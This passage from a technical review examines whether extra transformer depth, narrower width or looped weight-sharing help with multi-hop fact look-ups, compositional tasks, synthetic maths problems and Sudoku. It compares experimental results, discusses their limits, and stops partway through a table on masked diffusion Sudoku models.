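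The experiment with two to five layers is too small to show whether the required depth grows linearly or logarithmically with the number of hops. If 90 per cent accuracy counts as success, the networks needed three, four and five layers for two, three and four hops, which fits one extra layer per hop. At the 80 per cent threshold that Yao and colleagues used, the networks needed three, four and four layers, the same numbers that the doubling procedure needs in the pointer task. The case for linear growth rests mainly on the order of look-ups inside the trained network and on the restricted proof.

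### Deeper networks and longer chains

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers could not handle chains longer than those they were trained on. These networks and a 4-layer one learned facts about 200 entities linked by 10 relations. The curriculum added 15,000 questions for each new chain length, but only after the network had reached 95 per cent accuracy on unseen questions of the current length.

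The four-layer network got no further than two or three hops. The deeper networks often learned longer chains with the same number of questions per length. All the networks had the same width, so the 24-layer network had six times as many parameters in its layers as the four-layer one. The more successful networks also got more data, because the curriculum added another 15,000 questions after each success.

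The way ordinary transformers store facts suggests why they fail on questions with more hops than those in training. Training on three-hop questions favours storing facts in the layers that carry out the first three look-ups, but not where a fourth look-up could use them. Extra layers make room for another copy of the facts, but the network must still learn to store one there.

Two-hop questions make this problem easier to see, because an eight-layer network has more than enough layers for them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. They kept 5 per cent of the facts out of the training questions, so the network learned them only as individual facts. It answered most new questions correctly when only the first hop used one of these facts, but when the second hop used one, accuracy stayed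 near zero even after 3.5 million training steps.

The researchers traced the failure to the upper layers. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper ones pass it on. When they blocked the attention in layers 6 to 8 that the second look-up relies on, accuracy on two-hop questions dropped almost to zero. Blocking the corresponding attention for single facts had little effect. Training on a fact by itself therefore does not teach the upper layers to look it up.

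Zhang and colleagues also compared looped transformers with 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers, and the deeper ones did better on the two-hop questions that the ordinary network had failed. In all four, the upper half reuses the weights of the lower half, so any fact stored in the lower half is also available in the upper half. The comparison therefore shows only that larger looped networks did better than smaller ones, not that adding layers to an ordinary network solves the problem. The four-layer version had just two distinct layers and reached about 10 per cent when neither fact had appeared in a two-hop question during training.

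Changing the training data can also solve the problem, without extra layers or looping. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an ordinary eight-layer network and showed it each fact a second time, with a placeholder token that moved the fact into the position of a second hop. The network then answered questions that combined facts it had never seen in a two-hop question. The method failed when only these held-out facts appeared in the new format, and also when training included no two-hop questions. The experiments covered only two hops, so it is unclear whether the method works for longer chains.

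### Whether trained models use more layers for longer chains

A network may have many layers without using more of them for harder questions. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* with short stories about families. Each sentence gives one relation between two people, and the model has to complete a final sentence stating how two of the characters are related. These relations are in the input, but the model still has to know that a father's brother is an uncle.

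The researchers read out the answer that each layer would give if it were the last. They also replaced a relation in the story and tracked which layers carried the change to the final token. Before any training on the task, the answer appeared at about the same layer for short and long chains in smaller models. In a few larger models, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, answers to easier stories began to appear several layers earlier.

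They then trained GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and Pythia models with 12 to 32 layers on 1,000 stories. When they trained all the weights, the correct answer appeared in later layers for longer chains, especially in the larger models. When they used LoRA, which trains only small additions to the attention weights, the answer appeared at about the same depth for every chain length. Both versions of the largest GPT-2 model they examined in detail still used more layers to move information between tokens when the chain was longer.

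Models that used more layers did not generalise further. Models trained with LoRA on stories of up to 10 hops kept their accuracy on stories of 11 to 15, while the fully retrained models became less accurate. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully retrained models already used all their layers on the trained lengths. The longer stories may be a lenient test, though, because the family trees have only three generations and long chains contain many sibling relations, which often leave the answer unchanged.

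These findings concern how one network handles different questions, and provide little evidence on whether a deeper network needs less data. Even the 12-layer models learned the trained chain lengths from 1,000 stories. All the models were also pretrained on large amounts of text, so 1,000 stories is not comparable to 1,000 sequences for a network that starts from random weights.

### What extra depth does when questions are scarce

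The most direct evidence comes from larger networks that Yao and colleagues trained from scratch on their smaller dataset. These were the size of GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) and GPT-2 Large (36 layers), so they were wider as well as deeper than the 12-layer network. All three networks needed the same number of questions, 20,000 for three hops and 80,000 for four. With 8,000 three-hop questions, accuracy was 12.6 per cent for 12 layers, 13.9 for 24 and 22.0 for 36. The larger networks had only one run each, so the small rise may be chance.

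The four-layer network also learned three hops from 20,000 questions, so once a network had enough layers for the look-ups, going from four to 36 did not visibly reduce the data it needed. But the training set sizes were far apart, and the experiment would have missed the difference if a deeper network needed 10,000 questions and a shallow one needed 18,000. These results are therefore not a clear second example of the benefit seen in the 1,000-sequence experiment, where the six-layer network beat a four-layer one that could also have followed three hops.

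The theory of Wang and colleagues also gives little reason to expect depth to remove the data requirement. Their exponential lower bound applies to statistical query algorithms whatever the depth of the network they train. In their analysis, including shorter chains in the training data removes the exponential requirement. Their task differs from the questions about people, but the type of training data matters a great deal in both cases.

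Depth mainly seems to provide room for successive look-ups. This is closer to expressivity than to inductive bias, but the experiments do not separate the two. Yao and colleagues do not report whether the shallow networks fitted their training questions, and they did not test whether more questions would help. Suitable weights may exist even for very shallow networks, since *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes ways a wide enough single layer can answer k-hop questions. One way needs vectors whose length grows with R^k, where R is the number of relations. With 20 relations and four hops, R^k is 160,000, so replacing depth this way requires very long vectors.

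Stored facts also make it harder to check expressivity in the usual way. In the pointer task, a network can train on fresh strings almost without limit. The smaller dataset has only 50,000 three-hop questions, so a network that trains on all of them and answers them all correctly may have memorised the answers. The larger dataset has 16 million four-hop questions, which would make it better for testing whether four or five layers can learn the task when data is plentiful. Networks of several depths that pass this test could then train on the same smaller training sets, with the number of parameters held fixed in one series and the width in another.

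## Trading depth against width at a fixed number of parameters

In most of the comparisons so far, the deeper network had more parameters as well as more layers. Researchers can keep the number of parameters equal by making the deeper network narrower.

### What an extra layer costs in width

With the customary proportions, the formula that Petty and colleagues use for one layer comes to 12W², where W is the width and attention accounts for a third of the total. A network with L layers therefore has about

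$$12\,L\,W^2$$

parameters. This count leaves out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

Because the formula squares the width, keeping the number of parameters fixed means dividing the width by the square root of the increase in depth. A network with 4 layers and a width of 1,344 has about 12 × 4 × 1,344² = 86.7 million parameters. A network with three times the depth and a width about 1.7 times smaller, with 12 layers and a width of 768, has about 84.9 million. In the pointer experiment, a six-layer network would have needed a width of about 104 to have about as many parameters as the four-layer network with a width of 128.

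Narrowing the whole network also shrinks the vectors that carry information from layer to layer. Petty and colleagues avoided this by narrowing only the feed-forward part. In a 12-layer network with a width of 768, that part normally has an inner size of 3,072. Doubling the number of layers without adding parameters means cutting the inner size to 768, which raises attention's share of the layers' parameters from a third to two thirds. At 36 layers, attention would use all of them.

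Neither way of keeping the parameter count fixed isolates depth completely. Narrowing the whole network leaves the deeper model with fewer dimensions in each vector, while narrowing only the feed-forward layers leaves it with more attention parameters in total.

### Compositional tasks after training on text

Petty and colleagues built three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and pretrained each model on about 131 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned the models on four tasks, each with a fixed training set. The test inputs were out-of-distribution because they combined familiar elements in new ways.

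| Task | What the model has to do | Depth after which accuracy levels off |
|---|---|---|
| COGS | Translate a sentence into a logical description of its meaning | 4 to 6 layers |
| COGS-vf | The same, in a notation without numbered variables | 2 to 4 layers |
| GeoQuery | Turn a question about US geography into a database query | 2 to 4 layers |
| English passivization | Rewrite an active sentence in the passive | No clear limit |

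Deeper models generally did better than shallower ones of the same size, but on three of the four tasks the first few layers gave nearly all the gain. The gains levelled off at about the same depths in all three families. On the fourth task, extra depth helped fairly steadily in the two smaller families and irregularly in the largest, although the deepest models in that family still beat the shallowest.

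The narrow feed-forward blocks do not explain why the generalisation gains stopped so early. Language modelling performance got worse once the blocks' inner size fell below the model's width, but in the largest family it kept improving up to 24 layers, well past the depth at which accuracy on COGS levelled off.

Deeper models could have gained on the four tasks because they were better language models. Petty and colleagues measured language modelling by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A one-layer model's perplexity was 1.59 times that of the best model in the smallest family and 1.99 times in the largest. To remove this advantage, they took each deeper model from the point in pretraining where its perplexity matched the shallow model's final value, and trained that version on the tasks. In the 134-million-parameter family, deeper models still generalised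 better on COGS, up to six layers. The deeper models had seen less text by then, which makes the result somewhat more convincing, but it rests on one run per condition. Deeper models also generalised better on COGS when compared at equal in-distribution loss.

On COGS, depth helped almost only with lexical generalisation, where a familiar word appears in a new role. For instance, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. COGS also tests structural generalisation, where the sentence itself has a new shape, such as relative clauses nested more deeply than any in training. Even deep models in the largest family systematically failed these structural tests, where a general preference for applying the same rule again should have helped most.

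These experiments are therefore good evidence that depth has some benefit beyond that of adding parameters, and weaker evidence that it biases networks towards compositional rules. They provide little evidence on whether depth helps when training data is limited, because all the models were pretrained on a large amount of English text and the researchers did not vary the size of the task training sets.

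### Grade-school mathematics with unlimited examples

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained networks from scratch on computer-generated word problems, so pretraining on text could not affect the result. Each problem describes how quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, depend on one another, and asks for one of them. The sentences come in random order, many quantities are irrelevant to the answer, and all arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. The model writes out its solution step by step, and a program checks every step as well as the final number.

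In the harder version of the dataset, training problems have up to 21 arithmetic operations and test problems have up to 32. No test problem has the same solution template (the sequence of steps with names and numbers removed) as a training problem. This version has at least 90 trillion templates for problems with 21 operations, so a model cannot memorise them.

The researchers compared five depths at two sizes, one with about 80 to 90 million parameters in the layers and one about twice as large. They narrowed the whole network, which usefully complements the other method. The table's averages cover 26 tests, 18 of them on problems longer than any in training. The last two columns show the larger models on the harder dataset, with the question placed after the problem.

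| Layers | Width, smaller size | Average accuracy | Width, larger size | Average accuracy | 21 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2% | 1,920 | 68.6% | 71.7% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 1,344 | 91.3% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| 12 | 768 | 91.9% | 1,088 | 92.1% | 99.8% | 88.0% |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5% | 960 | 95.0% | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 832 | 94.7% | 99.8% | 90.9% |

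The 20-layer network of the smaller size beat the 4-layer network of the larger size by 25 percentage points with less than half as many parameters, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain the shallower network's lower score. As in the compositional tasks, most of the gain came from the first few extra layers. At the smaller size, going from 4 to 8 layers added 18 points, and going from 8 to 20 added fewer than four. Eight layers were already enough to score about 99 per cent on problems of the trained length, so further layers mainly helped with longer problems.

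Depth may matter here even though the model writes down its intermediate results and can read them again. The training solutions contain only the necessary steps, so the model has to work out which quantities it needs before it starts writing. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a layer's vectors whether a given quantity was necessary. The classifiers were accurate at lower layers for quantities close to the one in the question, but only at upper layers for quantities several dependencies away. This fits a search that works backwards from the question, layer by layer, much like the successive look-ups in the multi-hop experiments, but it does not prove that the model uses the information the classifiers found.

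Ye and colleagues note that a single layer may perform more than one step of such planning, so t steps do not necessarily require t layers. They add that a model would need less depth if the solutions it was trained on spelled out the backward search.

Training data was not limited in these experiments. The generator produced new problems throughout training, about 51 million sequences for each dataset, and the researchers chose not to study how many examples a model needs. The advantage of depth must therefore come from expressivity, easier optimisation or better extrapolation to longer problems, not from resistance to memorising a small training set.

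The four-layer results suggest that optimisation was at least partly responsible. The wider four-layer network can represent practically anything the narrower one can, yet its average was lower, so a lack of capacity does not explain the difference. All the networks trained on a given dataset shared one peak learning rate, which may have suited some shapes better than others. The published figures are also the best of two seeds and two ways of generating the answer, so they do not show how much the results varied between runs. The gap between four and eight layers is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ranking of 12, 16 and 20 layers could be.

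### Where width can replace depth

On some graph problems, extra width is as good as extra layers. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) studies how wide a transformer must be if its number of layers stays fixed while the number of nodes in the graph, n, grows. Each node has its own token, which lists that node's neighbours.

The first example is the ring problem behind the lower bound for pointer chains. The conjecture that more layers are needed as n grows applies only if the width grows noticeably more slowly than n. Two layers are enough if the width instead grows in proportion to n, which is a fairly small change. Such a graph has only n connections, so attention can collect all of them in one token.

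For another problem, depth and width are interchangeable in a more literal way. The network has to decide whether a directed graph contains two nodes that point at each other. Yehudai and colleagues proved that any transformer with the usual connections that add a layer's input to its output must satisfy

$$m\,p\,H\,L \ge c\,n,$$

where m is the width, p the number of bits per number, H the number of heads, L the number of layers and c a constant. With heads and precision fixed, halving the width means doubling the minimum depth this bound requires. In the pointer task, by contrast, each extra layer can double the length of the chain. The limit here comes from the volume of information, because each token starts with a list of n entries and a narrow vector cannot hold it. If no node has more than d connections, a single layer with a width of about d log n is enough.

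These theorems do not compare networks with equal numbers of parameters. They assume that the feed-forward part can compute any function of a single token, and in the constructions its size can grow polynomially in n. A two-layer solution may therefore need many weights.

In the experiments in the same work, Yehudai and colleagues did fix the total number of parameters while varying depth and width on several graph problems. On some tasks, wide, shallow models were as accurate as deep ones and ran much faster, since layers have to run one after another. Many graph datasets average fewer than 40 nodes per graph, so an ordinary transformer is already wider than its input is long. It can then gather most of the graph in one place, so it may not need to solve a task step by step even if the task looks sequential.

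This is a reason not to generalise from the word problems to all algorithmic tasks. Depth should matter most when the network cannot gather the relevant information in its early layers, or when the remaining computation is too hard for one feed-forward step.

### Depth and a few hundred examples

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers of different depths on small training sets. It uses template tasks, in which a template is a string with placeholders and each example is made by filling the placeholders with symbols. The templates in the depth experiment were αβα, with the label +1, and αββ, with the label −1, so "K R K" and "M T M" get +1 and "K R R" gets −1. The test strings contain only symbols that never appeared in training, so memorising facts about K and R doesn't help. The network has to learn to check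 whether the third symbol matches the first or the second.

For n training samples, the researchers drew from an alphabet of n symbols. Each sample uses two different symbols, so on average a symbol appears in only two samples, whatever n is.

In experiments with networks of several depths, trained at several learning rates, depth had no clear relationship to performance on new symbols with 512 samples. With 1,024 samples, deeper networks typically did better.

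The template task is the only one in this section for which expressivity is not in doubt. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer learns any task of this kind and generalises to unseen symbols if it is wide enough and sees enough sufficiently varied samples. The proof covers a model in which only the last set of weights is trained and the rest stay at their random starting values. Any benefit from depth is therefore more likely to come from optimisation or inductive bias than from an ability to represent patterns that shallow networks cannot.

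However, the deeper networks were also larger, because the researchers changed the depth and kept everything else at its base setting, including a width of 128 and 16 heads of size 64 in each layer. The attention weights alone add about 524,000 parameters per layer, so a four-layer network has twice as many attention parameters as a two-layer one. Other comparisons in the same study suggest that size itself is not what helps. At 1,024 samples, wider vectors generally made results worse, although more heads per layer made them better. These comparisons cannot replace a test of different depths at the same total number of parameters.

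The lack of a pattern at 512 samples also has more than one possible explanation. Training batches held up to 1,024 samples, so the whole training set fitted into one batch, and 1,000 passes through it gave only about 1,000 weight updates. Smaller batches, which mean more updates, gave better results at this size, so a relationship with depth might have appeared with longer training. A poor learning rate could also harm generalisation even when the training loss was close to zero, so networks that fitted the data almost equally well had learned different rules.

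Here the benefit of depth appeared when the training set grew, whereas in the pointer experiment depth made a visible difference with 1,000 sequences and hardly any with 3,000. One possible explanation, though only a guess from two tasks, is that depth matters mainly near the amount of data at which networks start to succeed, and that this amount differs from task to task.

Even where depth helped, another change may have helped more. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added to each attention head one trainable parameter that makes it easier for a token to attend to identical tokens. This gave the network a useful inductive bias without additional layers, and on several template tasks it reduced the number of samples needed by about a factor of ten.

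### The argument for width from text prediction

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue that many language models have too many layers. They trained 30 transformers with 2 to 80 layers on web text and measured how well each predicted the next token. According to their analysis, every width has a critical depth, beyond which more layers increase the loss even though they add parameters. They propose that this depth grows roughly as the width to the power 0.44. As a simpler rule, they recommend never using more layers than about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width.

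They attribute this to the training signal weakening on its way back from the output. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. In their networks, gradients shrank roughly exponentially from the last layer to the first, and more slowly in wider networks. The early layers of a very deep, narrow network would therefore learn little while still using up parameters.

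At a width of 512, the loss fell from 3.945 with 2 layers to 3.435 with 16, then rose to 3.468 with 24. Fahim and Karim treat this as direct confirmation, but the loss fell again to 3.441 with 32 layers. Each shape had only one run, and all runs used the same random seed, so the experiment cannot show whether differences this small would hold with other starting weights.

The comparisons at a roughly fixed size are more informative. Lower losses are better.

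| Approximate size | Loss by number of layers |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 layers: 2.847; 24: 2.821; 48: 2.839; 64: 2.897; 80: 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 16 layers: 2.553; 24: 2.534; 40: 2.519; 56: 2.585; 72: 2.681 |
| 7 billion | 32 layers: 2.298; 64: 2.417 |

At one billion parameters, models with 12, 24 and 48 layers had nearly the same loss, and only the very deep, narrow models did clearly worse. At seven billion, the 64-layer model had 7 per cent fewer parameters than the 32-layer one and used about 10 per cent less computation, so the two were not quite matched. No shallower model was tested at that size, so it is unclear whether 32 layers are too many, too few or about right.

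The practical rule does not fit these results well. It allows about 19 to 21 layers at the widths of the best models for the three sizes, but those models had 24, 40 and 32 layers. Fahim and Karim also trained every shape with the same peak learning rate and without any of the known techniques for stabilising very deep networks, which they acknowledge might raise the critical depth.

Their data agree with those of Petty and colleagues more than the title suggests. Both groups found that, at a fixed size, loss on text first falls with depth and then rises, so extremely shallow models and extremely deep, narrow ones did worse than those in between. In Petty and colleagues' smaller models, the best depth was 5, 12 or 24 layers, depending on the family.

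Loss on text is a poor guide to algorithmic generalisation because it is an average over all tokens, most of which need little step-by-step computation. A large improvement on the few that need more would hardly change the average. Ye and colleagues make this point about mathematical reasoning, which is a tiny part of ordinary training text. Petty and colleagues found that depth still made a difference on COGS when they compared models with the same perplexity, so equal loss on text does not mean equal generalisation. Fahim and Karim also trained on each piece of text only once, so their models could not overfit to a small, reused training set, which is the situation in which extra depth is supposed to help.

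Weak gradients could still be a problem on algorithmic tasks, since they depend on how the network is built and trained, but the limit may be at a different depth. At a width of 576, the practical rule allows about 16 layers, yet the 20-layer network of that width had the highest average accuracy of any network its size on the word problems. At a width of 128, somewhat below the range Fahim and Karim used to fit their formula, the rule would allow about 12 layers, twice as many as the deepest network in the pointer experiment had.

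## Adding depth by repeating the same layers

One way to make a transformer deeper without adding parameters is to narrow its layers. Another is to apply the same block of layers several times, as a looped transformer does, which doesn't require narrowing them.

### How looping works

Suppose a block has two layers and the network applies it six times. The tokens' vectors pass through both layers, and the result goes back into the first layer as new input. After the sixth pass, the network reads out its answer. If h₀ holds the starting vectors and f_θ is the block with weights θ, the network computes

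$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1,\dots,L,$$

and takes the answer from h_L. Its effective depth, the number of layer applications in one forward pass, is 12. It needs as much arithmetic as an ordinary 12-layer network of the same width but has only a sixth of the parameters in its layers.

Looping lets researchers vary depth and parameter count separately. Applying the two-layer block six times instead of once raises the effective depth from 2 to 12 layers without adding parameters. Using 12 separate layers instead of the looped block adds parameters at the same effective depth.

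Sharing weights also affects learning. Training adjusts a shared weight according to the sum of its effects at every repetition,

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\theta}=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\theta_t},$$

where θ_t stands for the copy used in pass t. If a network needs the same look-up at three successive steps, a loop only has to learn it once, and all three uses contribute to the training signal. The six-layer network that Sanford and colleagues trained on 1,000 sequences had to learn its one-hop look-up separately in layers 4, 5 and 6.

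Sharing weights restricts a network when its steps differ. Pointer doubling needs one kind of layer to copy the preceding letter, another to find the match and a third to join pointers. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) proved that a single looped layer can do all three jobs if it is large enough. Their construction turns a network of L layers, only R of them distinct, into one layer applied L times. The new layer has R times as many attention heads and a feed-forward part roughly R times as large. For the k-hop task, one layer with at most three heads is enough if the network applies it once for each layer in Sanford and colleagues' theorem.

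### Matching deeper networks on synthetic tasks

Saunshi and colleagues tested whether training produces such solutions. One task was to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers and give the total without intermediate steps. Another was the k-hop task, using strings of 256 letters drawn from a four-letter alphabet. The table shows accuracy on the hardest version of each task.

| Distinct layers | 32 numbers, block applied once | 32 numbers, looped to depth 12 | 32 hops, block applied once | 32 hops, looped to depth 6 |
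|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 49.0% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 38.8% | 99.5% | 59.4% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 60.7% | 96.6% | 73.0% | 99.5% |

An ordinary 12-layer network scored 100 per cent on the additions, and an ordinary six-layer one scored 99.6 per cent on the hops. At the same effective depth, networks that repeated a single layer did about as well as those whose layers were all distinct.

They found the same on a symbolic version, using arithmetic modulo 7, of Ye and colleagues' word problems. One layer scored 24.5 per cent when applied once, 52.3 per cent when applied twice, 69.9 per cent when applied four times and 73.2 per cent when applied eight times. Eight separate layers also scored 73.2 per cent.

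Much of this gain probably comes from greater expressivity, since a one-layer transformer of moderate size cannot follow even one hop. The experiments are good evidence that a deeper network's extra parameters are unnecessary on these tasks, but they did not vary the amount of training data, so they don't show that depth reduces the number of examples needed.

The hop results also don't match the depth thresholds in the original pointer experiment. An ordinary three-layer network scored 97.2 per cent on 16 hops here, whereas the three-layer network of Sanford and colleagues followed only two hops reliably. If each extra layer doubled that number, a six-layer network would follow 16 hops, not 32. The two groups may have used networks of different widths or generated their strings differently, so accuracies should not be compared between the studies.

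### Language models with repeated layers

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. Their reference model had 24 separate layers and about a billion parameters, and the looped models reached the same effective depth by repeating fewer distinct layers. "Closed-book" questions require facts that the model must have stored in its weights. The "primitives" are small synthetic puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", which resemble short pointer chains.

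| Layers | Perplexity (lower is better) | Closed-book questions | Maths word problems | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12, applied once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12, applied twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 8, applied 3 times | 8.19 | 8.5 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| 6, applied 4 times | 8.42 | 8.2 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| 4, applied 6 times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

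The model with 12 layers applied twice beat the 24-layer model on mathematics by five points, although it had half the parameters and was worse at predicting text. Both have an effective depth of 24, so depth cannot explain the difference. But the mathematics scores show no clear trend as the number of distinct layers falls, and another 12-layer design that repeated only its middle layers scored 28.3. The five-point lead may therefore be partly luck. All four looped models in the table beat the 24-layer model on the primitives, so the evidence there is more consistent.

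Looped models did worse on closed-book questions, as one would expect if facts take up parameters. Like Petty and colleagues, Saunshi and colleagues compared models at equal perplexity, by plotting each model's scores against its perplexity at many points during training. At the same perplexity, looped and ordinary models did about equally well on closed-book questions, but the looped models did better on mathematics and on questions about a supplied text.

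The researchers also tested whether making layers alike helps without reducing the number of parameters. They trained a model with 24 separate layers and added a penalty that pulled the weights of each block of four layers towards those of the next block. The corresponding weights became almost parallel (cosine similarity of about 0.98 or more). The model's perplexity was 7.38, about the same as the reference model's. It scored 36.4 on mathematics and 57.2 on the primitives, and did slightly better on closed-book questions. Making layers alike therefore seems to help even when the model keeps all its parameters. A weaker penalty improved mathematics only slightly and lowered the score on the primitives to 42.5, so the benefit does not increase steadily with the strength of the penalty.

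This is an inductive bias in a fairly strict sense, but it arose from training on a huge body of text, not a small training set. Saunshi and colleagues leave open why it occurs.

### An explanation based on the loss landscape

One proposed answer concerns optimisation. Every setting of the weights has a loss, which can be pictured as the height of a landscape that training moves down. Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, describe this landscape as a valley with a river along the bottom. The loss rises steeply up the sides of the valley but changes slowly along the river, and moving far downstream allows the model to learn difficult patterns.

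They conjecture that an ordinary transformer produces a U-shaped valley with a broad, flat floor, where training soon gets stuck. A looped transformer would produce a narrow V-shaped valley whose walls vary in steepness. Training would bounce between the walls, and some of that movement would carry it down the river. The valley's shape depends on the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Eigenvalues near zero correspond to the river. The larger ones are similar in size in a U-shaped valley and differ widely in a V-shaped one.

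Gong and colleagues examined the idea with two toy models, an ordinary one that applied a single layer of simplified attention once and a looped one that applied it three times. Both had to predict the last token of a short sequence from the first three. The sequences came from a random process with fixed transition probabilities, and the researchers called a sequence hard if its probability was low. Both models quickly mastered the easy sequences. The ordinary model then stopped improving on the hard ones, while the looped model's accuracy on them rose from 44.65 to 54.72 per cent after epoch 150. The curvature of the loss stayed nearly constant for the ordinary model, but for the looped model it flattened, became more varied and then settled.

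These measurements fit the conjecture but do not show that looping caused the late improvement. The looped model had three times the effective depth, and three separate layers might have improved in the same way. The accuracies were also measured on the training sequences, so they show how well each model fitted its data, not how well it generalised. The proofs about faster progress assume the two valley shapes, so they depend on the conjecture being right. Training that starts without loops and adds them later reached reasoning performance comparable to looping throughout, with less computation. This fits the idea that loops matter mainly once the easy patterns are learned, though the landscape may not be the reason.

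### Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles

The most striking results with little data come from Sudoku. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that repeatedly revises its answer. The benchmark, Sudoku-Extreme, has 1,000 very hard training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles.

The model stores the puzzle x, its current answer y and a working state z. It updates z six times from x, y and z, then updates y once from y and z. One round repeats this cycle three times. Each of the 21 updates uses the same two layers, so the effective depth of a round is 3 × 7 × 2 = 42. After each round, training compares the model's answer with the solution and adjusts the weights, and the next round starts from the current y and z. At test time the model runs 16 rounds, or 672 layer applications.

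| Version | Effective depth per round | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 42 | 5 million | 87.4% |
| Four layers, fewer repetitions | 48 | 10 million | 79.5% |
| Separate networks for updating y and z | 42 | 10 million | 82.4% |
| Two layers, far fewer repetitions | 12 | 5 million | 73.7% |
| Two layers with attention | 42 | 7 million | 74.7% |

Going from four layers to two raised accuracy by almost eight points, and Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the poorer result with more layers to overfitting. The four-layer version applied its layers fewer times, so its effective depth was about the same and it mainly had more distinct weights. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict what Sanford and colleagues found, although it sounds like the opposite. Using separate networks for y and z is a cleaner test of adding weights, because it doubles the parameters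 while leaving the effective depth at exactly 42. This lowered accuracy by five points.

On 1,000 puzzles, repeating the same two layers more times helped up to a point, even though adding distinct layers did harm. Accuracy with the repeated layers rose from 73.7 per cent at an effective depth of 12 to 81.9 at 20 and 87.4 at 42, then fell to 84.2 at 72.

Two details limit how far this applies to transformers trained on 1,000 examples. First, the training set contained 1,000 shuffled copies of every puzzle, all consistent with the rules of Sudoku, so the network trained on about a million boards derived from 1,000 originals. Sanford and colleagues used no such copies. Second, the network that scored 87.4 per cent has no attention. It mixes information between the 81 cells with a small feed-forward network and, judging by the parameter counts, so does the four-layer version. The comparison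 between two and four layers therefore involves no transformer in the usual sense. With attention, the two-layer model scored 74.7 per cent on Sudoku, but it scored 85.3 per cent on large mazes, where the version without attention scored zero.

The overfitting explanation is plausible but unproven. Jolicoeur-Martineau concedes that no theory supports it, and the comparison reports test accuracy but not training accuracy. It also leaves out an ordinary network with 42 separate layers, which would show what sharing contributes. The closest substitute is a 27-million-parameter network that answered in a single pass and solved none of the test puzzles, but it also lacked the repeated rounds of correction. Those rounds may matter a great deal. For the model's predecessor, an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation found that they raised accuracy on a different set of puzzles from 19 to 39 per cent,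 while the repetition within each round added only about three points.

### A loop that still overfits

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reran the Tiny Recursive Model on the same 1,000 puzzles and their copies, with a slightly different training recipe. In its two runs, accuracy on new puzzles peaked at 88.4 and 88.1 per cent, then fell late in training to 70.0 and 84.6 per cent while training accuracy kept rising. The runs therefore differed by 0.3 points at their best and 14.6 points at the end. The original two- and four-layer models differed by eight points, but their results were reported without a range, so it is hard to say how reliable that difference is.

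Their own model replaces y and z with one state s. Each pass mixes the network's new output into the old state,

$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\,s + a\,f_\theta(s+x),$$

leaving out a rescaling of s. The rate a differs between the entries of the vector. At a rate of 1, an entry holds only the latest output, while at a low rate it averages over many passes. The answer comes from the slow entries alone.

Setting every rate to 1 turns this into a plain loop. Both versions have the same number of parameters and an effective depth of 42 per round, and each reuses its weights on every pass.

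| Update rule | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All rates 1 (plain loop) | 99.3% | 55.0% |
| One rate of 1/7 for every entry | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| Rates from 1 down to 1/49 | 95.6% | 91.2% |

The plain loop fitted the training boards best and did worst on new puzzles, so sharing weights does not prevent overfitting by itself. Changing how the state evolves raised test accuracy by 36 points. Glass and colleagues argue that the slow entries act as a regulariser, because information has to persist over many passes before it can affect the answer. Whatever the reason, the gain is one of the clearest effects of inductive bias in the Sudoku work, because the plain loop already had ample capacity.

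Shuffled copies also seem to be a poor substitute for new puzzles. Another looped model, SFPRM, averaged 73.6 per cent at its best checkpoints on the 1,000-puzzle set. Its developers reported 96.6 per cent after training it on 5,000 distinct puzzles, although their runs may have differed in other ways.

### Sudoku from 1.8 million boards

If separate layers do worse only because data is scarce, the problem should disappear with a large training set. In *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models*, Carballo-Castro, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 1.8 million 9 × 9 Sudoku boards. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden cells, predicts all of them at once, fills in the ones it is most confident about and repeats. With 40 steps instead of five, the model can fill in fewer cells at a time, leaving uncertain ones for later.

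| Layers | Valid boards, 5 filling steps | Valid boards, 40 filling steps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 separate | 65.2% | 95.8% |
| 18 separate | – | 96.6% |
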